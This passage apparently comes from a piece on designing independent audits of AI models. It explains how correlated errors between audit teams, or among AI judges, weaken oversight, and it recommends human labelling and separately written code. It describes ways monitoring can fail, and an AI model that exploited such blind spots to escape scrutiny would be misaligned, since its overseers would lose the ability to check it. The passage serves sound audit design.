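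Two teams with no financial ties can still make the same mistakes if they trained together or use the same software. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for this. If each team misses a fault with probability p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss it with probability

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

With p at 30%, as in the joint audit example, a ρ of 0.5 raises the chance that both teams miss the fault from 9% to 19.5%. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of teams is equivalent to no more than two independent ones. Researchers often use AI models to label features, and Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. At least one team should therefore have people label the most important features.

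A second team that runs the first team's code will repeat any bug in it. The second team should write its own code for the main measurement and use the escrowed code only if the results differ, to find out why. Writing new code takes longer, so the original agreement, made before either side knows what the first team will find, should guarantee the second team a set number of days with the model.
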